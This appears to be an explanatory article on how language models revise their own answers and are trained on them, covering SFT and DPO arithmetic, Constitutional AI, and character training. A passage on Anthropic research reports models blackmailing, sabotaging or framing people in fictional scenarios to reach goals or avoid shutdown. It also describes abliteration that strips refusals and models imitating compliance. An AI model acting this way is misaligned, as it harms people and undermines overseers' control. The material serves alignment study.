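# Self-revision and self-training in language models: effects on style and accumulated error

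## Two loops: rewriting an answer and training on the result

Self-revision and self-training both feed a language model's output back into a language model. In self-revision, a model rewrites its own answer, usually after criticising it, and the model stays the same. In self-training, developers take answers that a model produced and train that model, or its successor, on them. Developers of AI assistants have combined the two by writing down the character they want, having a model rework its answers to fit the description, and training on the reworked answers. They can then repeat the process with the new model. Repetition could affect a model's style and its mistakes in several ways, and telling these apart requires knowing what each loop changes.

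### How training changes a model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a prompt x, the model therefore has a probability π(y | x) for every possible answer y. It produces an answer by drawing one token at a time, so the same prompt can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is later training, on much less data, that makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

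Suppose a user writes, "My bread came out flat again. What am I doing wrong?" To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model has only three possible answers. The blunt answer, with probability 60%, is that the yeast is dead. The warm answer (30%) expresses sympathy and suggests that the yeast might be old. The stray answer (10%) is a list of more questions about bread instead of a reply, which a model fresh from pretraining might produce. The developer wants the model to give the warm answer more often.

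The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gives the model the question and the warm answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, which here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Raising the warm answer's probability to 50% would reduce this value to 0.69. SFT lowers the blunt answer's probability only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one.

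Other methods start from preference pairs. In each pair, a judge (a person or a model) has compared two answers to the same prompt and marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. A developer can use many such pairs to fit a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single score r for an answer. The common approach models the probability that a judge prefers a warm answer to a blunt one as σ(r_warm − r_blunt), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If judges pick the warm answer three times in four, r_warm has to exceed r_blunt by ln 3, about 1.1.

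Reinforcement learning then uses those scores. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scores well. Left alone, this would push the model towards the single highest-scoring answer, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. A number β sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about where this process ends up if it works perfectly:

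π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The rest of the formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If the blunt and stray answers score 0, the warm answer scores ln 3, and β is 1, the warm answer's 0.3 triples to 0.9. The total before rescaling is then 1.6, and the new probabilities are 56% warm, 38% blunt and 6% stray. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, the factor is nine and the warm answer reaches 79%.

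Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same target without a separate reward model or any generating during training. It works on the pairs themselves and measures how far the model has moved from the reference on each answer. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

In the bread example, the warm answer's probability has grown by a factor of 1.875 and the blunt answer's has shrunk to 0.625 of what it was. The ratio of those factors is 3, which corresponds to a three-in-four chance that warm beats blunt, matching the judges' verdicts. Only relative changes in probability affect the loss, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. If the same answer wins every comparison, no finite gap between the two minimises the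 loss. More training on that pair always widens the gap, and only β, the learning rate and the decision to stop limit it. This matters for self-training because the procedure that makes the pairs often determines the winner in advance.

### Rewriting with a fixed model

Self-revision involves none of this machinery. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write it as

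V(t+1) = R(V(t))

where V(0) is the original text and R is a model together with a fixed instruction and fixed sampling settings. One application of R is a pass. The weights never change, so the tenth pass uses the same R as the first, and any difference in what R does comes from the text going in or from the luck of the draw. A text that comes back unchanged, with V(t+1) = V(t), is an exact fixed point. That is a strict standard for prose, since a model may go on moving a comma for ever. Wu and colleagues therefore also define an approximate fixed point: two consecutive passes in which the edit distance stays below 2% of the text's length and the word count changes by less than 3%. (Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the next.)

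The steps inside R vary. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) describe a loop in which one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft, and rewrites the draft using the feedback, with a different prompt for each step. They ask for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. The loop stops after a set number of passes, or earlier if the feedback signals that the text needs no more work. Unlike in the formula above, the model receives all the earlier drafts and feedback at each pass, so the next version depends on the whole history and not just the latest text.

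In one pass on the bread question, the model follows the developer's constitution, a written statement of the principles its answers should fit, which include being kind and admitting when it is guessing. In its draft, the model bluntly states that the yeast is dead and tells the user to test it in water at 80 °C and buy more. In its critique, it notes that the tone is curt and that the draft presents a guess as a fact. In its revision, it sympathises over the two flat loaves, calls old yeast its best guess, and suggests stirring a spoonful into water at 80 °C with some sugar and waiting ten minutes for foam.

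The revision is clearly better in character, but it repeats the draft's error. Water at 80 °C kills yeast, so even a fresh packet would fail the test. The model critiqued the draft against a constitution that doesn't cover water temperature, and a model that has just written 80 °C may well miss the error on a second reading.

### Training on the rewritten answer

*Self-Refine* and similar methods improve one answer while the model is in use. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of loop from work that uses written feedback as a training signal. Revising the bread answer leaves the model unchanged, so the next person with a flat loaf still has a 60% chance of getting the blunt reply.

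To make the change last, the developer turns the revision into a training example. The example pairs the user's question with the revision, as if it had been the model's first reply, and leaves out the draft, the critique and the instructions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) built examples this way. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model similarly writes the preferred answers under a standing instruction that describes the character, but the training data contain only the user's prompt and the answer. Training on such examples pushes a model to give, without an instruction, the kind of answer that previously required one.

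The developer could also keep the draft and use DPO, marking the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected. Neither SFT nor DPO removes the mistaken "80 °C". SFT raises its probability along with that of everything else in the revision. DPO has little effect on its probability, because both answers contain the figure and the comparison roughly cancels there.

Training on model outputs becomes a loop when the new model writes the next batch of data. In a sequence of models M(0), M(1), M(2) and so on, M(j) generates answers and may revise them, and the developer then trains M(j+1) on the result. Each such cycle is called a round. A single round changes how the model answers everyone, including people whose questions were not in the data, whereas revising an answer does not change the model, even after ten passes. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go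 through many rounds, though their developers have not published the full details.

The developer has to choose which weights each round starts from. In restarted training, every round starts from the same original model, so M(j+1) is the original model trained on data from M(j). In continued training, M(j+1) starts from M(j) itself. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and point out that with restarts, only data passes from one round to the next. In continued training, the weights carry over too.

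In either loop, the bread answer carries style, character and an error. Its sympathetic opening is style, which is anything that can change in an answer while its claims stay the same, including word choice, tone, rhythm, length and layout (which Lambert treats separately as format). Its readiness to admit a guess is part of character, the dispositions and values that show in a model's answers across many subjects. Style and character can be hard to tell apart. A model that attaches "my best guess" to everything it writes, sure or unsure, has picked up the phrase without the candour. The 80 °C figure is an error, meaning a false claim or a faulty step, and it remains one however highly the model rates the answer. Finding it takes an external check, a test that does not rely on the model's own opinion. Here a thermometer and a packet of yeast would be enough.

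### What repetition can do

Either loop may reach a point where a revision pass returns its input unchanged, or a training round produces a model that answers as the previous one did. Mathematicians call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and Roe and colleagues take their title from this term. An answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good, since the bread answer could do so while still giving the water temperature as 80 °C.

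Training on sampled answers can eliminate a rare answer by chance, even when nothing selects against it. Suppose one answer in a hundred suggests that the dough rose for too short a time, and the developer samples a hundred answers for the next round. The chance that none of them contains the suggestion is 0.99^100, about 37%. A successor that copies its data exactly will then never make the suggestion, and neither will any later model trained only on that successor's output. In other samples, the suggestion appears two or three times and becomes more common for a while. This sampling drift has no direction on average, but once an answer disappears, only data from elsewhere can restore it. Model collapse is the more general decay in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content, then variety, then quality.

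Growth in one direction requires something that favours the same kind of answer every time. In the bread example, reinforcement learning raised the share of warm answers from 30% to 56%. If that model becomes the new starting point and the new reference, and the reward stays the same, the next round raises the share to 79% and the one after that to 92%. Each round triples the odds of a warm answer against a blunt one, even though the judges' three-in-four preference hasn't changed and none of them asked for a model that is warm nine times in ten.

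Repeating the loop can also improve the model if the selection favors answers that are actually better. Suppose four in ten of the model's answers give a sensible water temperature, and a baker discards the rest. The remaining answers are all right on that point, so a model trained on them could well do better than the one that wrote them. But the baker can only choose from what the model wrote, so if every answer wrongly says 80 °C, there is nothing to train on. If the model does the sorting instead and rates 80 °C highly, training reinforces the mistake.

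The outcome therefore depends largely on what selects the data, and also on where each round begins. If reinforcement learning restarts from the original model every time, with the original as reference and the reward unchanged, the warm answer comes out at 56% in every round. But a restart doesn't always stop the climb. If the developer used SFT and kept warm answers three times as readily as the others, and each fresh model copied its data perfectly, the warm share would still go from 30% to 56% to 79%, because the data would carry everything the discarded weights had held. Real copying is imperfect, or "lossy" as Roe and colleagues call it, so a restarted model keeps some of the original's habits. How much a restart limits the climb therefore depends on how much the copying loses.

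## Critique and revision against written principles

The loop in the bread example follows Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. They wanted to take a model that followed instructions well, including harmful ones, and make it harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. Critique and revision happen in the first stage, which uses supervised learning. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a model comparing answers instead of people.

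### How the supervised stage works

Bai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then send a critique request, asking the model for specific ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the researchers send a revision request, asking for a rewrite without any such content, and the new answer advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The original question and the new answer have the same format as any other exchange, so the researchers can repeat the procedure on them.

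Each principle in this constitution is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, in what they call an ad hoc way. Many address harm in general. Others are narrower and cover misogyny, help with crimes, suitability for young children, or whether the answer resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The procedure draws one principle at random for each pass, so the instruction varies, unlike the fixed R of the previous section. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so Bai and colleagues added worked examples of both to the prompt.

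They ran the loop on 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model generated the rest. Four passes per prompt gave about 731,000 revisions. They also took 135,296 ordinary requests written by people and sampled two answers to each from the helpful model, with no revision.

Bai and colleagues then started training from a pretrained model rather than the helpful model that had written the data. They trained it on the revisions from all four passes and on the ordinary answers, which they included to preserve helpfulness because the new model received only data from the old one.

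Crowdworkers then talked to the models and compared their replies. The new model was less harmful than the helpful model, but also less helpful. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, it became less harmful than that model too, though over-trained versions tended to use stock reassurances.

### What developers want from the loop

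One aim was to reduce the need for human labels. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of human judgements, but Bai and colleagues replaced all the judgements about harm with a short list of principles. They still used human labels for helpfulness.

They also wanted the goals of training to be readable. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, which isn't possible when the goals are implicit in tens of thousands of labels. A developer who changes a principle can generate new data without hiring anyone to label it.

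The third aim was to stop evasion. An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and in the wifi example the model declines and explains why. Crowdworkers in the new comparisons had instructions to prefer non-evasive answers when two replies were equally harmless, which favoured the new models.

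Revision also supplies examples of behaviour that the model doesn't yet show unprompted. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If a thoughtful refusal turns up once in ten thousand samples, most batches of training data won't contain one, even after its probability triples. When explicitly asked to rewrite its answer, the model can produce such a refusal for nearly every prompt. Fine-tuning then makes these refusals common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Bai and colleagues describe this as the main purpose of the supervised stage.

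Developers can use the procedure for more than reducing harm. Bai and colleagues expected that it could change a model's writing style, tone or personality, and developers have since used it to shape character, sometimes with constitutions written in the first person. Bai and colleagues also warned that, because the procedure needs fewer people, developers might release models that nobody has watched closely enough.

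### What the later passes add

To measure the effect of repeated revision, Bai and colleagues scored the first answer and each revision with reward models trained only on human judgements. The harmlessness score and a combined harmlessness and helpfulness score rose with every revision, but the score for helpfulness alone fell. Some of that fall seems unavoidable on prompts like these, since the most helpful answer to the wifi question is a working method.

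The paper advises caution about the rising scores because reward models become less calibrated at high values, where a gap between two scores is a poorer guide to human preference. The gains from the third and fourth revisions, which start from high scores, are therefore the least reliable. When the authors read the texts, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was harder to see.

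In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first answer gives tips. The first revision calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, but the procedure requires a revision anyway, so the model adds a few words about the cost of groceries. The third critique asks for firmer discouragement and a statement that theft is illegal, which the answer already contains. The revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle drawn for that pass was the one about children. The fourth revision no longer mentions the law and ends with general advice to be ethical and respectful.

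After the first pass, this answer kept changing without clearly improving. The third pass made it sterner, and the fourth softened it again. Training used the revisions from every pass, so a sequence like this one would add four slightly different moralizing answers about theft to the data.

Later measurements also show that the first pass achieves most of the improvement. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini against twelve principles they chose to be unlike its training. With the principles in the prompt but no revision, 7.7% of the judgements recorded a violation. One cycle of a loop adapted from *Self-Refine* reduced this to 1.8%. Letting the loop continue reduced it to 1.4% but used nearly three times as many tokens. The first cycle achieved about 93% of the total reduction.

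The model already complied almost always with a second constitution, which asked only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One cycle of the same loop raised violations from 0.27% to 0.60%. If this test used 500 prompts and three principles, as seems likely from the percentages, violations rose from four to nine in 1,500 judgements, which could easily be chance. The rise is still consistent with a worry that Bell and colleagues took from *Self-Refine*, that needless revision can damage a good answer. In their method, the model rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises only if a rating falls below 3.

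Bai and colleagues tested constitutions with different numbers of principles and found no significant effect on the harmlessness score. They report that a larger set made the revisions more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this.

Which principle the model receives may matter more. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, replaced the constitution with articles of the French penal code. A classifier first assigned each prompt to one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the model then criticised and revised its answer once, with the relevant articles in view. For comparison, they ran four passes with randomly drawn principles in the manner of Bai and colleagues. Across 1,000 adversarial prompts, GPT-5 judged these shares of the answers harmful:

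| Model | First answer | Four passes, random principles | One pass, relevant articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

A second judge model produced the same ranking. But the legal version also had a different revision request, which banned anything that might encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context". That wording could help a good deal against prompts that disguise harmful requests. The experiment shows that one pass can beat four, but not how much of the advantage came from relevance.

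### Whether the critique causes the improvement

Bai and colleagues read the critiques that their largest model (52 billion parameters) had written. Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. Still, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

The instructions probably caused some of the overstatement. Four of the 16 critique requests ask for the "strongest argument" that something was wrong with the answer, so a model critiquing a faultless answer has to either invent a fault or ignore the request. Even so, it is odd that inaccurate critiques led to good revisions.

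So they tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Small models did better with a critique. For large models they saw no noticeable difference, although revisions with critiques scored very slightly higher throughout. The paper's introduction states without qualification that critiques improve harmlessness, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

A critique may make little difference for large models because the revision request already names the kinds of content to remove. A large model can recognize instructions for breaking into a wifi network as such content without writing a critique first, whereas a critique may help a small model find the problem. Bai and colleagues kept the critique partly because it might expose subtler harms and partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The second reason is weak if the model would have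 made the same revision without the critique, because the critique would then not explain the change.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, from earlier in 2022, had made a similar comparison on summaries of text passages. Researchers gave a model either its answer alone or the answer with a critique, and asked for a better version. Critiques appeared to help only when the model wrote several and the researchers kept the one the model rated most helpful. Writing several direct rewrites with similar effort and keeping the best seemed to work better, though the results were noisy. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws in answers that they failed to describe in their critiques. A revision might therefore correct a fault that the critique doesn't mention.

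*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* separates the critic's role from the reviser's more cleanly. Its experiments on writing tasks kept the first draft and the reviser fixed and swapped a smaller critic for a larger one. A judge model rated the larger critics' feedback more highly, but on average the reviser followed it hardly any better and the texts improved hardly any more. When the critique was fixed and the reviser was larger, the reviser followed the feedback substantially better and the texts improved substantially more. A good revision may therefore be stronger evidence of a capable reviser than of good feedback.

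Critiques can still make a difference, apparently more when they suit the reviser than when they merely look impressive. In the same work, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic, rewarding feedback that identified a real weakness, that this particular reviser acted on, and that improved the intended point. It outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training.

Some developers try to make the revision depend on the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) has a critic list required changes, instructs a reviser to use only those, and then trains a Mistral model on the revised answers. The same instructions require the reviser to refuse unsafe requests, so an answer could become safer even if the critique was useless. A better test would be to give the reviser a critique of a different answer and see whether the revision gets worse.

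How well revision works also depends on the kind of fault. "Remove anything illegal" is easier for a model to follow than "correct any mistakes", which gives no hint of where a mistake might be. *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark that scores critiques by the corrections they produce, found that of the models it tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, improved by criticising its own solutions. The success of revision in removing harmful content is therefore little reason to expect it to remove the 80 °C from the bread answer.

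### Self-critique in small models

If small models need the critique more, a bad critique should hurt them more. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, and a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All four normally refuse many harmful requests. To isolate the effect of self-critique, they first suppressed these refusals by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The models were not trained on the revisions.

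The two Llama-based models improved most. The reasoning version eliminated harmful content in several of the six 15-prompt categories. Gemma and Qwen improved much less, mostly because they didn't recognise the answer as harmful when critiquing it, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make it more effective. Llama 3.1 often recognised the harm but, when revising, added a warning to the dangerous instructions instead of removing them.

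The Llama-based models' better self-critique results may reflect their tolerance of abliteration as much as their ability to criticise themselves. Abliteration barely changed their scores on tests of knowledge and morality, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement dropped from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, Qwen nearly always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, although it could still pick out harmful behaviour in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models kept the knowledge but had trouble applying it in an open-ended critique.

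The study also didn't test revision without a critique. The revision prompt told the models to refuse if the question was harmful, but Gemma and Qwen often didn't. A critique that found nothing wrong, or offered improvements, may have made them less likely to refuse. This would fit what Bai and colleagues saw in their small models, where the critique had more influence on the result. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) ran both stages of Constitutional AI on a model of similar size, Llama 3-8B.

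### Training on the revisions, or on the whole loop

The revisions work as training data. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of its own revised answers, then tested it without showing it the constitution. A judge model rated its compliance at 4.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.68 before training and 4.65 for the full loop, in which the model could see the constitution. DPO on pairs of drafts and revisions reached only 1.70, but that run used a much lower learning rate and fewer epochs, so the result doesn't compare the methods fairly.

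Yet when the authors put the fine-tuned models back into the loop, the final answers could turn out worse than those of the ordinary model. They suggest that the models had learned to imitate the look of a compliant answer by mentioning principles by name and copying the structure of good revisions. The models' self-evaluation then passed answers that didn't comply in substance. This is only a possible explanation, but it would be a problem for a second round, because the model that has to find the faults would have learned to write answers whose faults it doesn't detect.

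A newer approach also trains models to write the critique. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to write a draft, a critique and a final answer in a single response, using whatever principles the prompt contains. The models first learned the format from examples with critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded final answers that a judge model preferred to the draft. This reward alone would encourage the model to write bad drafts and then fix them, so the judge also compared each draft with one from the untrained model.

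On principles not seen in training, a judge preferred the trained models' answers to the prompted loop's in 67% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained models also revised far more often. Where both methods had revised, the judge preferred the trained models' answers in 55% to 83% of comparisons, and for two of the five models the advantage was within the margin of error. Human raters also preferred the trained models' answers, though somewhat less strongly.

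Bell and colleagues suggest that this may work because models are better at judging whether an answer fits a set of principles than at writing one that fits at the first attempt. They found some support for this in reinforcement learning, where they got gains even when the judge was an untrained copy of the model. They also concede that a model might learn to write final answers that the judge prefers but that don't follow from the critiques before them. Their reward does little to prevent this, since the judge compares the answers and the other rules check format and length.

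## Training a model on its own account of its character

Constitutional AI started as a way to make a model less harmful, and its revisions mostly removed content, such as a hacking method or a tip for shoplifters. Developers now use related methods to give a model a manner and a set of values, which requires the model to add content by writing answers that show this character. In some pipelines, the model also writes descriptions of itself, which become its training data.

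### From harmlessness to character

Anthropic first used character training on its assistant, Claude, with Claude 3 (*Claude’s Character*, 2024). It wanted Claude to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, arguing that the people we admire do more than avoid harm. It saw these traits as more than a product feature because they affect how a model acts in new and difficult situations.

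In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's character work, called the method a variant of the Constitutional AI pipeline. Researchers wrote a list of traits, many of them in the first person. Claude generated messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. It then wrote several answers to each message with the traits in view and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. The researchers also checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

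Where it could, Anthropic avoided giving Claude narrow opinions and preferred traits that describe how to approach a question. Only one trait directly addressed whether an AI can be sentient, and it described such things as hard to tell. The company also speculated about giving Claude broad traits and letting it adopt its own considered views.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Fortune). The document is over 35,000 tokens long. Some of its content was already public because a user had coaxed Claude Opus 4.5 into reciting it from memory. Askell had also confirmed that Anthropic used it in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

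Anthropic also stated that Claude uses the constitution to construct four kinds of training data: material that helps it learn the document, conversations to which the document might be relevant, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. The company can use all of them to train future versions of Claude. This confirms that the loop exists in a leading commercial model, though Anthropic did not disclose the amount of such data or the number of rounds. According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, several Claude models also commented on drafts of the constitution and often supplied first-draft text, though Askell wrote most of the document.

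Anthropic gives Claude reasons instead of bare rules because it believes that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. For example, Anthropic worries that if Claude learns to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when that doesn't serve the person, it could generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If so, the reasoning shown in a training example should matter as well as the behaviour.

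### Reasons in the training data

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on a failure they had found in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes did something plainly unethical to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three scenarios in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

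They first used Claude to invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, again kept only the transcripts with good behaviour, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. This time the rate fell to about 3%.

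The assistant makes the same decision in both datasets but gives different amounts of ethical reasoning. In a published example without the instruction, it mostly weighs its assigned goals and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In an example with the instruction, it sets out its obligations, acknowledges that the performance metric is unfair, and looks for a proper channel to object. All the reasoning is in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

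Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the result, since some measurements were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. But the instruction both lengthened the deliberation and told the model which values to hold, so the better answers may have worked because they expressed those values more plainly.

A model trained on scenarios so close to the test may just learn the test. The researchers therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations, draft the user's message and improve it. Claude then answered under an instruction encouraging it to follow the constitution, reviewed the exchange against the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit more closely. Three million tokens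 of this data lowered the rate to about 1%, matching the effect of about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

The final rewrite of the answer accounted for most of the gain. When the researchers left it out, the rate was 19%, not far below the untrained model's 22%. When they instead left out the step that improved the user's message, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to do the writing and report the effect on the same model. In the terms of the first section, they ran one pass of self-revision and one round of SFT.

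The rewrite's contribution is less clear. The first answer already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewrite added a second attempt, a view of the finished exchange, and the relevant section of the constitution, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The tests also measured misconduct, not accuracy, so a rewrite could introduce a factual error without affecting the score.

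Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Claude wrote drafts, a fresh instance criticised and revised each one, and a scoring step removed those that still fitted badly. The reviser could copy a good draft unchanged, which the procedure of Bai and colleagues did not allow. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

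The prompts for this pipeline show that the researchers expected it to routinely produce verbal habits and invented facts. They banned the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily to prevent repetition. In notes for a related dataset, they complained that a lot of the generated system prompts began with "You are". They also told the reviser, which was the same kind of model that had written the documents, to be especially critical of detailed claims about the outside world, because the documents are synthetic and an inaccuracy could teach a model trained on them to make things up.

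To see whether the gains survived reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only generic training, while the other three had also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three had then trained on high-quality answers, either about harmlessness or about the model's own values. All four went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The advantage from the documents and answers persisted, and alignment continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning encouraged behavior consistent with the earlier training, so the experiment didn't test what happens when rewards conflict with that training. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

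A model can also learn a description of a character without making that character its default. The model didn't fully treat the account of Claude's character as an account of itself. It gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

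### How Open Character Training works

*Open Character Training*, which Maiya and colleagues published in November 2025, targets the default directly. It was the first openly available implementation of character training, so outsiders can inspect every step, which they can't do with Claude. The researchers trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas. Some personas concerned manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Others concerned values: a loving persona, a "flourishing" one devoted to the good of humanity, and a deliberately malicious one.

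The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten statements by hand. The statements are in the first person, so they read as a self-description and not as instructions to a judge. The constitution for the humorous persona, for example, includes a statement about being comfortable acknowledging its own imperfections with humour. The researchers adjusted the wording after testing early models.

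The second step is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and an instruction to embody it, while the student receives neither. Both answer the same prompts, which combine a standard dataset with new prompts written to bring out the character. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

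As the first section noted, a model trained without an instruction in its prompt can learn to follow it without seeing it, so here the character becomes the default. Given a constitution c and a prompt x, the teacher samples an answer y from p(y | x, c), and training raises π(y | x), the student's probability of giving that answer without the constitution. If c had been in the student's prompt, training would have raised π(y | x, c) instead, and the model could have learned to be warm only when told to be. In the bread example, adding a constitution to the prompt might raise the probability of the warm answer from 30% to 90%, but only while it is there. Training without the constitution raises the original 30%. Training also makes the rejected answers less likely, and because these are samples of the student's old default, this moves the default further toward the new character.

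The teacher's answer is preferred in every pair, because no judge compares it with the student's. Training therefore also rewards anything else that distinguishes GLM, the teacher, from the student, including the phrases it uses often, the usual length of its answers and its mistakes. DPO on pairs with a fixed winner has no natural stopping point, as the first section explained. Maiya and colleagues restrained it with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They also added a small SFT term on the chosen answers to counter the risk that both answers become less likely.

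In the third step, called introspection, the partly trained student writes its own training data. It answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, giving 10,000 self-reflections. One prompt is a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography that covers its character, beliefs and values. The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same persona on both sides, usually with little or no guidance on the topic. Training ends with one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts.

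The researchers had two reasons to expect this to help. Earlier work on subliminal learning had found that a persona can spread from one model to another through data with seemingly irrelevant content, if the models share an origin. Other work had changed a model's apparent beliefs with documents that implied AI assistants held those beliefs. The researchers found the prose in the self-conversations far more varied than in the self-reflections. They report that including the self-conversations improved later output and reduced what they call model collapse, by which they seem to mean repetitive writing.

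Only the third step of Open Character Training, introspection, is self-training, and it happens once. The chosen answers in the second step come from a different, more capable model.

### How firmly the character holds

To test whether the character was more than an act, Maiya and colleagues asked models to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves. They then checked whether a classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas could still identify the right one. When only a system prompt supplied the persona, models frequently reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations as it runs, preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned models did best on average, and those trained with both distillation and introspection did better than those trained with distillation alone.

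In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The earlier answer could lead the trained model to keep the old manner. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when every classification is correct. It also gives the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from another method.

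| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after an ordinary first turn, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after an ordinary first turn, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
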